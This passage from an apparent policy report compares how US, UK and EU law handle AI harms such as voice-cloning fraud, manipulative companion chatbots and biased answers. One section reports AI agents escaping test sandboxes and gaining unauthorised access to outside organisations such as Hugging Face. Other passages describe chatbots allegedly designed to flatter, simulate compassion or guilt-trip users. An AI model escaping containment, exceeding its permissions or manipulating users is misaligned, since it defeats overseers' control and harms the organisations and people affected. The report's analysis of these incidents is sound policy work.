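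Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites a precedent from 2004, when the FTC declined to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because judging the slogan would have meant judging the news, which its chairman thought the First Amendment left to the public. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the statement's science, rejecting the idea that reducing bias in an AI system makes the system less accurate.

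Not every critic wants the FTC to drop the subject. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, considers parts of the proposal legally sound, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had other aims. Even the digital-rights groups accept that the FTC can pursue false claims about a product. The disagreement is over whether marketing a chatbot as helpful amounts to promising that it is politically neutral. The case is much easier when a company breaks a specific promise by giving the chatbot a specific secret instruction.

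The digital-rights groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot follows in every conversation. Such a rule would expose a slant in the instructions but not one that the company built in during training.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a security think tank, wants the FTC to go further and treat hidden foreign influence on AI answers as a possible material omission. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) describes "model grooming", in which foreign governments publish large amounts of free material so that AI systems will learn from it or cite it. It reports that state-aligned media are overrepresented in American chatbots' answers about international conflicts. FDD also wants the FTC to have companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's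 state media.

That would bring a security problem under consumer law fairly directly. Intent doesn't matter in a deception case, so the company need not have known that a foreign government was shaping its answers. But the FTC has no intelligence staff to decide which websites a foreign state controls. It would need a list from agencies that have recently cut the staff who worked on the subject.

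Even a final statement would not be binding. As the digital-rights groups point out, it would set out how the FTC interprets the law, and a court could disagree.

### Safety incidents as consumer cases

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated space for testing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had also left test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Loss of control over AI is a typical subject for a security institute.

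The FTC nevertheless opened an investigation in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described its subject as potential consumer protection violations. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

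The request for marketing materials points to the most promising case. If a company told customers that its systems were secure while its staff knew that models kept escaping from tests, the FTC could call that deception, provided the claim mattered to customers. It would have to decide only whether the company had described the models honestly, not how dangerous they were.

The FTC could also treat poor containment as unfair. It has long brought such cases against companies that let hackers steal customers' data, and a federal appeals court accepted the approach in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). In this case the developer's own model broke in. The organisations affected were not necessarily the developer's customers, but neither were the victims in *Neovi*. It is harder to say whether they count as "consumers". The FTC has often treated small businesses as consumers, and individuals whose data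 an escaped model exposed would certainly qualify. An intrusion that did little damage, though, may not count as a substantial injury.

Section 5 is weaker against dangers that have not yet affected anyone. An unreleased model that could help someone make a weapon has not misled customers or injured anyone. The unfairness test includes practices "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC could argue that repeated escapes make harm probable. It would struggle to make that argument about a capability seen only in testing.

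In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to keep AI models contained could fail for the same reason. To write an enforceable one, the FTC would need engineers who know how models escape, and CAISI is an obvious place to find them.

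CAISSI has testing expertise but sees unreleased models only if developers agree. The FTC can compel a company to hand over its internal records but has little experience in judging them. The FTC's investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Because the FTC Act mostly applies to businesses run for profit, the agency could question METR more easily than sue it.

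The investigation may also take staff away from fraud. In March 2026 an FTC consumer-protection official, Mufarrige (2026), described the agency's priority as "pocketbook issues", such as returning money to people misled by bad actors. Cloned-voice fraud fits that description better than escaped models, but the 50-page demands concern escaped models. Chairman Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which gives the FTC a political reason to be active on safety.

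Smalley reports that 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus in November to draft legislation on AI safety and arrange briefings after security incidents.

### The states

State attorneys general have their own laws against unfair and deceptive trading, and they have been quicker than the FTC to sue a leading AI developer. Florida was the first state to do so, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint accuses them of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The privacy group EPIC reports that Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting it as safe.

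On 14 October, the same day as the FTC's demands, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as a coordinated, bipartisan effort. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Flattery and simulated feelings are both on El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive mechanisms, so these are effectively manipulation cases, though not labelled as such. The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others, which makes their cases stronger than if they relied on emotional harm alone. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for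 younger users.

Some of the demands go well beyond ordinary consumer law. Xinhua reports that the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the complaint also covers security. A judge would have to connect any restriction on development to something OpenAI did to the state's consumers, and courts have no agreed test of alignment to apply. The demands about how ChatGPT treats its users look far more likely to succeed.

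These cases can be costly. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Pennsylvania instead used its professional-licensing law against Character.AI, alleging that some of the company's chatbot characters claimed to be licensed psychiatrists (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*). On fraud, the attorneys general have mostly pressed social networks to watch high-risk adverts more closely.

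The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. The president's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it also led to the FTC's statement on steered answers. In that statement, the FTC singles out Colorado's AI Act, which can make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from customers' use of their products. The FTC argues that a company that adjusted its system's answers to comply might be deceiving its users, and that federal law implicitly overrides state laws that conflict with it. The digital-rights groups reply that the agency has not identified any state law that requires deception, and that a policy statement cannot override state law.

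Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would do so for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Thirty-six attorneys general had written to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on such laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

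A federal law that blocked only AI-specific state statutes would not stop the suits against OpenAI, which rest on general consumer law. It would, however, prevent states from requiring voice-cloning firms to verify consent. A specific duty would help most there, because general consumer law is uncertain on that point.

### Whether "economic security" could include fraud

Obernolte also sponsors H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the testing centre a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026 and sent it to the full House. Both chambers would have to pass it for it to become law.

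The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went before the committee, would have the centre measure AI risks "including national security risks and economic security risks". It does not define economic security, so an ambitious director could argue that large-scale fraud threatens the economy. Americans aged 60 and over alone may lose tens of billions of dollars a year to fraud, and foreign gangs run many of the schemes. The director could also evaluate any AI system that seemed relevant, and would have to try to reduce the risk of misuse.

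Most of the bill's other wording suggests a narrower meaning. Its examples of risks to national or economic security are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would have to consult the science office, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but could choose whether to consult the FTC. Officials in Washington tend to use "economic security" for supply chains, trade secrets and competition with China. The bill could therefore cover fraud, but only if a director chose to include it, and a later director could reverse that choice.

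The limited funding would discourage that choice. The bill authorises $20 million a year, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised this to $100 million, according to the House Science Committee. Another withdrawn amendment would have added child safety assessments, the closest the committee came to giving the centre consumer protection work. The committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 8893, by 35–0, which would have NIST support standards for detecting AI-made content and disclosing its origin. Better detection might help a bank or phone company spot a cloned voice, but the bill would not require them to use it.

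A confidentiality clause could matter more than the definition. Under the bill, no federal, state or local government could use information that a developer gave the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. The clause protects the centre's access to models. But if a developer's own records, shared with the centre, showed that its model readily wrote scripts for romance scams, the FTC probably could not use them in a case against the developer. It would have to demand the records under its own powers, which it could do only if it knew they existed. The clause might not cover tests that the centre ran on a product anyone can buy, since the developer would not have supplied the results. The FTC could learn of the problem if the director published an evaluation, which the bill allows, but the bill does not require anyone to refer the problem to the FTC.

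## United Kingdom: an institute without enforcement powers and several regulators

Unlike its American counterpart, the UK's security institute has fraud in its remit. Its researchers also study persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, but they cannot make anyone act on their findings. Four main regulators handle enforcement, and each can impose heavy fines for part of the problem. Banks must refund most victims of payment scams, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

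### The renaming and the dispute over bias

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and "crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse" as the risks the institute would study. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

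In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added an instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This matters for fraud because criminals can use freely downloadable models.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported two objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed and did not know whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He warned that if the government ignored what data trains AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide which data to use.

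The government replied to Parliament ten days after the announcement. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that deciding what counts as bias was not central to its work. The department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and its work on AI assurance (checks that systems work as their makers claim).

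The first part of that reply contradicts the record. The institute's founding paper listed bias among the effects to test, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, had promised to examine "social harms like bias and misinformation". The second part answers Birtwistle's question, but weakly, because neither a grant competition nor assurance research gives anyone the power to make a company change. The government could have pointed instead to equality and data-protection law, which regulators can already enforce against biased systems.

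Persuasion was in neither list. The institute has kept publishing research on political persuasion, although a cautious official might read the exclusion of "freedom of speech" as covering it. The exclusion has more effect on tests of political slant, such as those CAISI ran on Chinese models in the US. If the British institute ran such a test on a chatbot, it would come close to deciding what counts as bias.

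### Research that nobody has to act on

Staff at the institute worked on the large persuasion experiments described earlier and have also studied reliance on AI. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute estimated that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and that 4% did so daily. Researchers from the institute and their colleagues also ran a month-long randomised trial with about 3,500 people, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They found no gain in emotional wellbeing from the more companionable versions.

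Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that two-thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

No law obliges a regulator, minister or company to respond to the institute's findings. Ministers created the institute without legislation, and they could change its remit in the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses to share a model before release. An alarming result on emotional reliance might still persuade Ofcom or the CMA to open a case, but only if their staff read it and decide that it falls under the laws they enforce.

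Ministers have recently focused on other risks. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's September statement to Parliament, dealt with AI agents that exceeded their instructions, including in the institute's own tests. It promised £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving agents, and did not mention fraud or persuasion. These priorities are defensible after a summer in which agents escaped from test environments, but they also fit Biber's theory of neglect. The institute has just over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), so assigning some to escaped agents leaves fewer to study romance scams.

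### What the four regulators can reach

| Regulator and main law | Maximum fine | Can act against | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | Traders who mislead or pressure consumers | Campaigns that sell nothing, and most harm to people who are not making a purchase |
| Ofcom: Online Safety Act 2023 | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if higher | Social networks and search services that fail to tackle illegal content | Lawful persuasion of adults, and for now many standalone chatbots |
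| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA): financial services law | No limit for firms it authorises | Banks with weak controls, and people who promote investments without permission | Suppliers outside finance, and in practice most fraudsters abroad |
| Information Commissioner: data-protection law | 4% of worldwide turnover, or £17.5 million if higher | Firms that misuse personal data, including voices | Messages that use nobody's data, and refunds for victims |

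Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court, whereas the FTC usually cannot fine a firm for a first breach. But the British test for unfairness is narrower in one respect. Apart from a list of practices that are always banned, a practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to change a consumer's decision about a product. Someone who sends bail money to a fake grandson is not deciding about a product. The American test is based on injury, so the court in *Neovi* could hold a website liable for injury to people who had never used it. The invented voice-cloning company, which only asks its customers to tick a consent box, would therefore probably face less risk from the CMA than from the FTC.

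The Information Commissioner may have a better case against the company. A recording of the grandson's voice is personal data, and the company needs a lawful reason to use it. A box ticked by a stranger is poor evidence that the grandson agreed. The law can also apply to companies abroad that offer services to people in the UK, though a fine may be hard to collect from one with no British assets. A case would protect the grandson's rights over his voice but leave others to deal with his grandmother's loss. It would also fail if the fraudster had used an invented voice, such as that of a fictional police officer.

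Ofcom is mainly responsible for adverts. The Online Safety Act already requires social networks and search services to assess and reduce the risk of fraud in what users post. Separate duties on paid-for scam adverts will apply to the largest services. Ofcom took comments on these duties until 2 October 2026 (Telecompaper, *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety*), and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects the whole Act to be in force by mid-2027. Until then, Ofcom has limited means to punish a platform for running a paid deepfake of Martin Lewis. The FCA can prosecute whoever placed an unauthorised investment advert, an offence that carries up to two years in prison, but that person is often overseas and using a false name.

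### A chatbot that is neither a social network nor a search engine

A companion app would be a hard case for this system if it wrote its own replies, did not search the web, gave users no way to share conversations, and played on an adult user's guilt whenever they tried to log off.

Ofcom cannot currently act against standalone chatbots. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, confirms that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone ones. When Ofcom opened a case against X this year over sexualised images made with Grok, this gap prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service in the same way.

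Parliament has given ministers a power to close this gap, but they have not used it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services through regulations. DCMS opened a consultation on 8 December that runs until 26 January 2027, and it plans to lay the regulations before Parliament in 2027.

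The Crime and Policing Act 2026 probably does not include a criminal offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, although Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists one. The House of Lords voted for such an offence in March, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* expected the government to oppose it and regulate through the Online Safety Act instead. DCMS's December account of the Act describes only the power to make regulations.

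Even when the regulations arrive, they may not cover the guilt-tripping companion, because the consultation concerns illegal content and making an adult feel guilty is not a crime. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) raised a similar objection on behalf of children, saying that the power is at the minister's discretion, does not define a chatbot and leaves out harms that are not illegal. The peer also complained that a child trapped in a damaging relationship with a chatbot has "nowhere to turn", since Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue.

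The CMA has a more promising route if the app charges a subscription. Consumer law bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that exploits a position of power over a customer. As with the FTC, its case would be strongest if guilt led a user to pay for another month. The Information Commissioner could ask how the company handles intimate disclosures, as it did with Snap's chatbot, My AI. The regulator issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in 2023 and closed the case the next year, after Snap had assessed the risks more thoroughly. That kind of case can improve how a company handles data without changing its farewell messages.

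The proposed regulations could matter more for fraud. DCMS intends the consultation to cover audio generators, which might include voice-cloning services. A cloned voice asking for help is not obviously illegal content when the software generates it, because the crime lies in how the caller uses it. A duty limited to illegal output could therefore miss most cloned-voice fraud. However, according to Clyde & Co, the power also allows regulations to limit the use of AI in committing or facilitating offences. If ministers used the power this way, they could require a consent check, and Ofcom would have a duty and a power over a supplier that now falls between regulators.

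### A lawful campaign at home

In the second test, a British version of the Wisconsin texting campaign, a domestic group uses a chatbot to text a million voters before a referendum. The chatbot identifies itself as a machine, and everything it writes is accurate.

The Information Commissioner has the clearest power over it because British privacy rules treat political promotion as direct marketing, so a campaign generally needs people's consent before texting them. A campaign that texted voters without consent would break the law however mild its messages were, but it would comply if the recipients had agreed to be texted or had contacted its chatbot first, however persuasive the messages were.

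The Electoral Commission oversees campaign finance. It can require campaigners to register and report their spending, and can enforce rules on showing who is behind digital campaign material. In 2025 the government proposed raising the Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 per offence to £500,000. The Commission does not judge whether an argument is fair. Nor does the Advertising Standards Authority, whose code excludes adverts meant to influence votes. The CMA has no trader to pursue. The Online Safety Act covers foreign interference, which is a criminal offence, but not open persuasion by a British group.

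Whether this is a gap depends on whether the campaign does harm. If the chatbot only gives accurate reasons, there is little for a regulator to correct. If it instead identifies anxious voters and frightens them with true but selective stories, El-Sayed and colleagues would call that manipulation, but the powers described above would be much the same.

British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013, partly because of broadcasting's special power to influence people. Supporters of tighter rules could argue that a chatbot that talks to each voter has a similar power. But the ban mainly stops wealthy groups from buying airtime. Unlike a rule aimed at persuasive chatbots, it doesn't require anyone to judge how persuasive a message is.

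### Refunds for payment-scam victims

Payment fraud is the only harm in this area for which the UK guarantees most victims some redress. Banks had long refunded payments that customers never approved, but customers tricked into approving a transfer depended on a mostly voluntary scheme until the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for payments made from 7 October 2024.

The victim reports the fraud to their own bank, which normally has five working days to pay but can pause this period to investigate. It then recovers half the cost from the bank or payment firm that received the money. Receiving firms previously had little financial incentive to look for criminals among their own customers, and sharing the cost gives them one. Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, except where the customer's vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist. They can refuse a claim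 if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

The cap is £85,000 per claim. The PSR had planned £415,000 but reduced it shortly before the rules began, after payment firms warned of the cost. The PSR counted 411 cases above £85,000 out of more than 250,000 in 2023, so the lower cap affects few people, but they are the ones with the largest losses.

If the retired engineer in Surrey had sent his £20,000 by bank transfer to a fraudster's British account under these rules, he could have expected nearly all of it back, with his bank and the fraudster's bank each paying about half. Facebook, where he saw the deepfake, would have paid nothing. The scheme would not have covered him if he had sent the money through his own account at a cryptocurrency exchange or paid into an account abroad.

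The refund rate has risen. The PSR reported that victims recovered 88% of the money lost in eligible cases in the scheme's first nine months, about £112 million, compared with roughly two-thirds of losses in 2023. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the newer figure leaves out payments the rules don't cover. Evidence that the rules prevent fraud is weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 20% fewer of these frauds in 2024, but the rules were not in force for most of that year. Losses then rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, and there is no comparison group to show whether they would have risen further without the scheme.

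Parliament designed the scheme in a way that leaves out platforms and AI suppliers. Under a 2023 law, the PSR had to require refunds for transfers through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant bank transfers, and its authority covers firms that take part in payment systems. Showing the advert that led to a payment does not make Facebook a participant. UK Finance traced about 70% of the 2024 cases to online sources, and banks have argued that technology companies should share the cost of refunds.

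The invented voice-cloning company's criminal customers take £208 million a year in 520,000 frauds. If every victim claimed and every bank deducted £100, banks would pay £156 million and victims would bear £52 million. The company would pay nothing, although a consent check would cost far less than these losses.

Extending liability to that company would be harder than extending it to platforms, because investigators can seldom trace a cloned voice to the software that made it. A duty to check consent would avoid this problem, because a regulator could test for the check without tracing any fraud.

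### The promised frontier AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. More than two years later, it has neither introduced a bill nor set a date for one.

Ministers have given different signals on legislation this autumn. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government that could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's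 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his alternative, a "Manchester Compact" that the UK hopes to agree while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is offering companies independent evaluations of their models, which remain voluntary.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued more directly against a domestic law. He thought the UK could not slow the most advanced AI by legislating alone, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His reason was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026).

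Two parliamentary committees disagree with the government. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined a fragmented set of regulators and gaps in protection, and called for comprehensive legislation with duties that increase with a system's risk. According to Business Quarter, the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a release. It also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

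Reynolds's argument is strongest where Britain depends on foreign companies choosing to release their best models there. It has little bearing on a rule requiring voice-cloning services to verify consent, because Britain would not lose much if it lost access to a service that refused to check. The reply that existing regulators can cope is also weaker for these harms than for bias, since the cases of the companion app and the cloning company both show limits in the laws those regulators enforce.

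But a frontier bill might not help much with either. The 2024 promise concerned a handful of developers, which would not include a small cloning firm that builds on a freely downloadable model. The committee's duty to prevent harm could reach further if Parliament applied it to companies that build products on other firms' models. Ministers could impose a consent check sooner by using their existing power under the Crime and Policing Act.

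## European Union: manipulation in the AI Act and in consumer law

The European Union (EU) is the main contrast to the British and American arrangements because one statute, the AI Act of 2024, covers both manipulative products and the most capable AI models. The Act also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), powers over both. The office can examine a developer's model and fine the developer, which neither the British nor the American testers can do. But the Act defines banned manipulation narrowly, and the office shares enforcement with several other authorities.

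### Manipulation on the list of systemic risks

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, the products that run on them, so the model behind ChatGPT is regulated differently from ChatGPT itself. The strictest model rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

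The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattack
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own safety framework a few months before it signed the Code, so signing meant it had to address the subject again.

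A developer that follows the Code describes how its model could cause each harm, measures the relevant abilities, decides for itself how much risk to accept and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. The Code therefore doesn't set a limit on how persuasive a model can be, but a developer that follows it must set one that officials can challenge.

The Code is limited in other ways. The small model that became highly persuasive after extra training in the British experiments would probably fall well below the threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fraud fits the definition poorly, since a fraudster deceives one household at a time. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, so it is left with the Act's general duty to assess systemic risks, which doesn't mention manipulation by name.

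The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations, request access to models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit responsible has 36 people to cover all four risks. The British institute has about three times as many technical experts.

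### The conditions of the two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, whatever the size of the model. Points (a) and (b) deal with manipulation and have applied since February 2025.

The wording changed a good deal during negotiations. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023), an early analysis by researchers at the University of Bath, compares the Commission's first draft with the European Parliament's amendments. The first draft of point (a) banned only "subliminal" techniques, and only if they caused physical or psychological harm, so it might not have covered a fraud that cost someone their savings. Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques and replaced the two types of harm with "significant harm". The final text kept both changes.

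The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break point (a) into four conditions, all of which an authority must prove:

1. **A system on the market or in use.** This covers both the company that supplies an AI system and whoever uses it. The Act exempts purely personal use, but the guidelines say that crime never counts as personal, so a fraudster is bound by the ban. Free, open-source software gets no exemption here.
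2. **A banned technique.** The technique must be subliminal (below conscious awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones as presenting false or misleading information.
3. **A distorted decision.** The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
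4. **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and on to the harm.

Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require any particular technique or a less informed decision. That makes it easier to use for children and older people. It is less useful for a lonely 40-year-old, because loneliness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. Parliament's 2023 version, which Zhong and colleagues quote, included "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text left them out.

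### A persuasive chatbot and a scam tool

The table applies point (a) to three cases: the guilt-tripping companion app, the invented voice-cloning service, and a campaign chatbot that sends anxious voters true but frightening stories chosen to suit their fears.

| Condition | Campaign chatbot | Companion app | Voice-cloning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so is each fraudster's use of it |
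| Banned technique | Probably manipulative | Probably manipulative | Deceptive in a fraudster's hands, though the service itself only produces sound |
| Distorted decision | Hard to prove for any one voter | Arguable, since the user stays longer than planned | Clear, since the victim sends money |
| Significant harm | Doubtful, since a changed vote isn't an obvious injury | Only where dependence becomes serious | Clear for large losses, arguable for £400 |

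The campaign has the best chance of escaping the ban, mainly because of the harm condition. Causation would be easier for a regulator to prove than for a voter who sued, because point (a) covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons". The regulator could rely on a controlled experiment showing that the messages changed votes, without identifying any particular voter they had persuaded. It would still have to explain why the changed votes were a significant harm. If the chatbot gave only accurate reasons and didn't exploit anyone's fears, the case would fail before the question of harm arose, because the chatbot wouldn't have used a prohibited technique.

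Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has required labels showing who paid for an advert and restricted the use of personal data to target voters. It would probably apply to a paid texting campaign, but it does not address how persuasive the messages are.

The companion app's makers could cite Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative cues often added little to a model's influence. They could argue that users stayed because they liked the conversation and that the guilt-tripping farewell messages had no effect. The authority would need evidence about this app, ideally the company's own comparison of how long users stay with and without those messages.

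In the voice-cloning case, the fraudster clearly breaks the ban, but an anonymous fraudster is as hard to fine as to arrest, so the supplier is a more useful target. Under the European Commission's guidelines, suppliers should not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way, and should build in feasible, proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A consent check that takes each customer a minute is probably both feasible and proportionate. This gives an EU authority a more direct argument against the cloning service than either the CMA or the FTC has.

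However, this argument relies on guidance, whereas another part of Article 5 places an explicit duty on suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks this ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the law's preamble, safeguards for tools intended to make intimate material should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

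That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. If it covered "a real person's voice" instead of "intimate material", it would fit the cloning service almost exactly, with no need to prove distorted decisions or significant harm. But lawmakers wrote it for one kind of misuse and left cloned-voice fraud to the general ban.

The AI Act also requires AI-generated audio to carry a mark that other software can detect. Services already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A bank or phone company might one day use these marks to flag suspicious calls. But victims can't hear them, a phone line may destroy them, and criminals who run a voice model on their own computers have no reason to add them.

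### Is the ban too narrow?

In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, Boine (2025) calls the Act's provisions on manipulation "critically under-inclusive", arguing that they focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation and rest on flawed assumptions about how rational people are. Boine proposes reading the key terms more broadly and redefining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves".

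Zhong and colleagues had already criticised Parliament's amendments for leaving "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive" undefined. The evidence that subliminal messages work at all is disputed, and the validity of the best-known study, which claimed in 1957 that flashing "Eat popcorn" during a film raised sales, has been repeatedly challenged. Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI had used such techniques, though they thought it might make them more effective by tailoring them to each person. They also proposed distinguishing manipulation, which distorts how a person reasons, from deception, which gives sound reasoning false information.

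The Commission's guidelines clarify some of this. They define all three techniques, with examples, and interpret the word "purposefully" loosely. A system can break the ban even if no one intended it to manipulate, for instance because it learned to do so from its training data. The supplier needn't have meant to cause harm either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban in the same way. The ban also protects people who notice the manipulation but can't resist it, which matters for users who know that their AI companion is a machine.

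Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the supplier has taken suitable precautions. A company that has measured how well its AI companion's guilt trips work could hardly claim that they were incidental.

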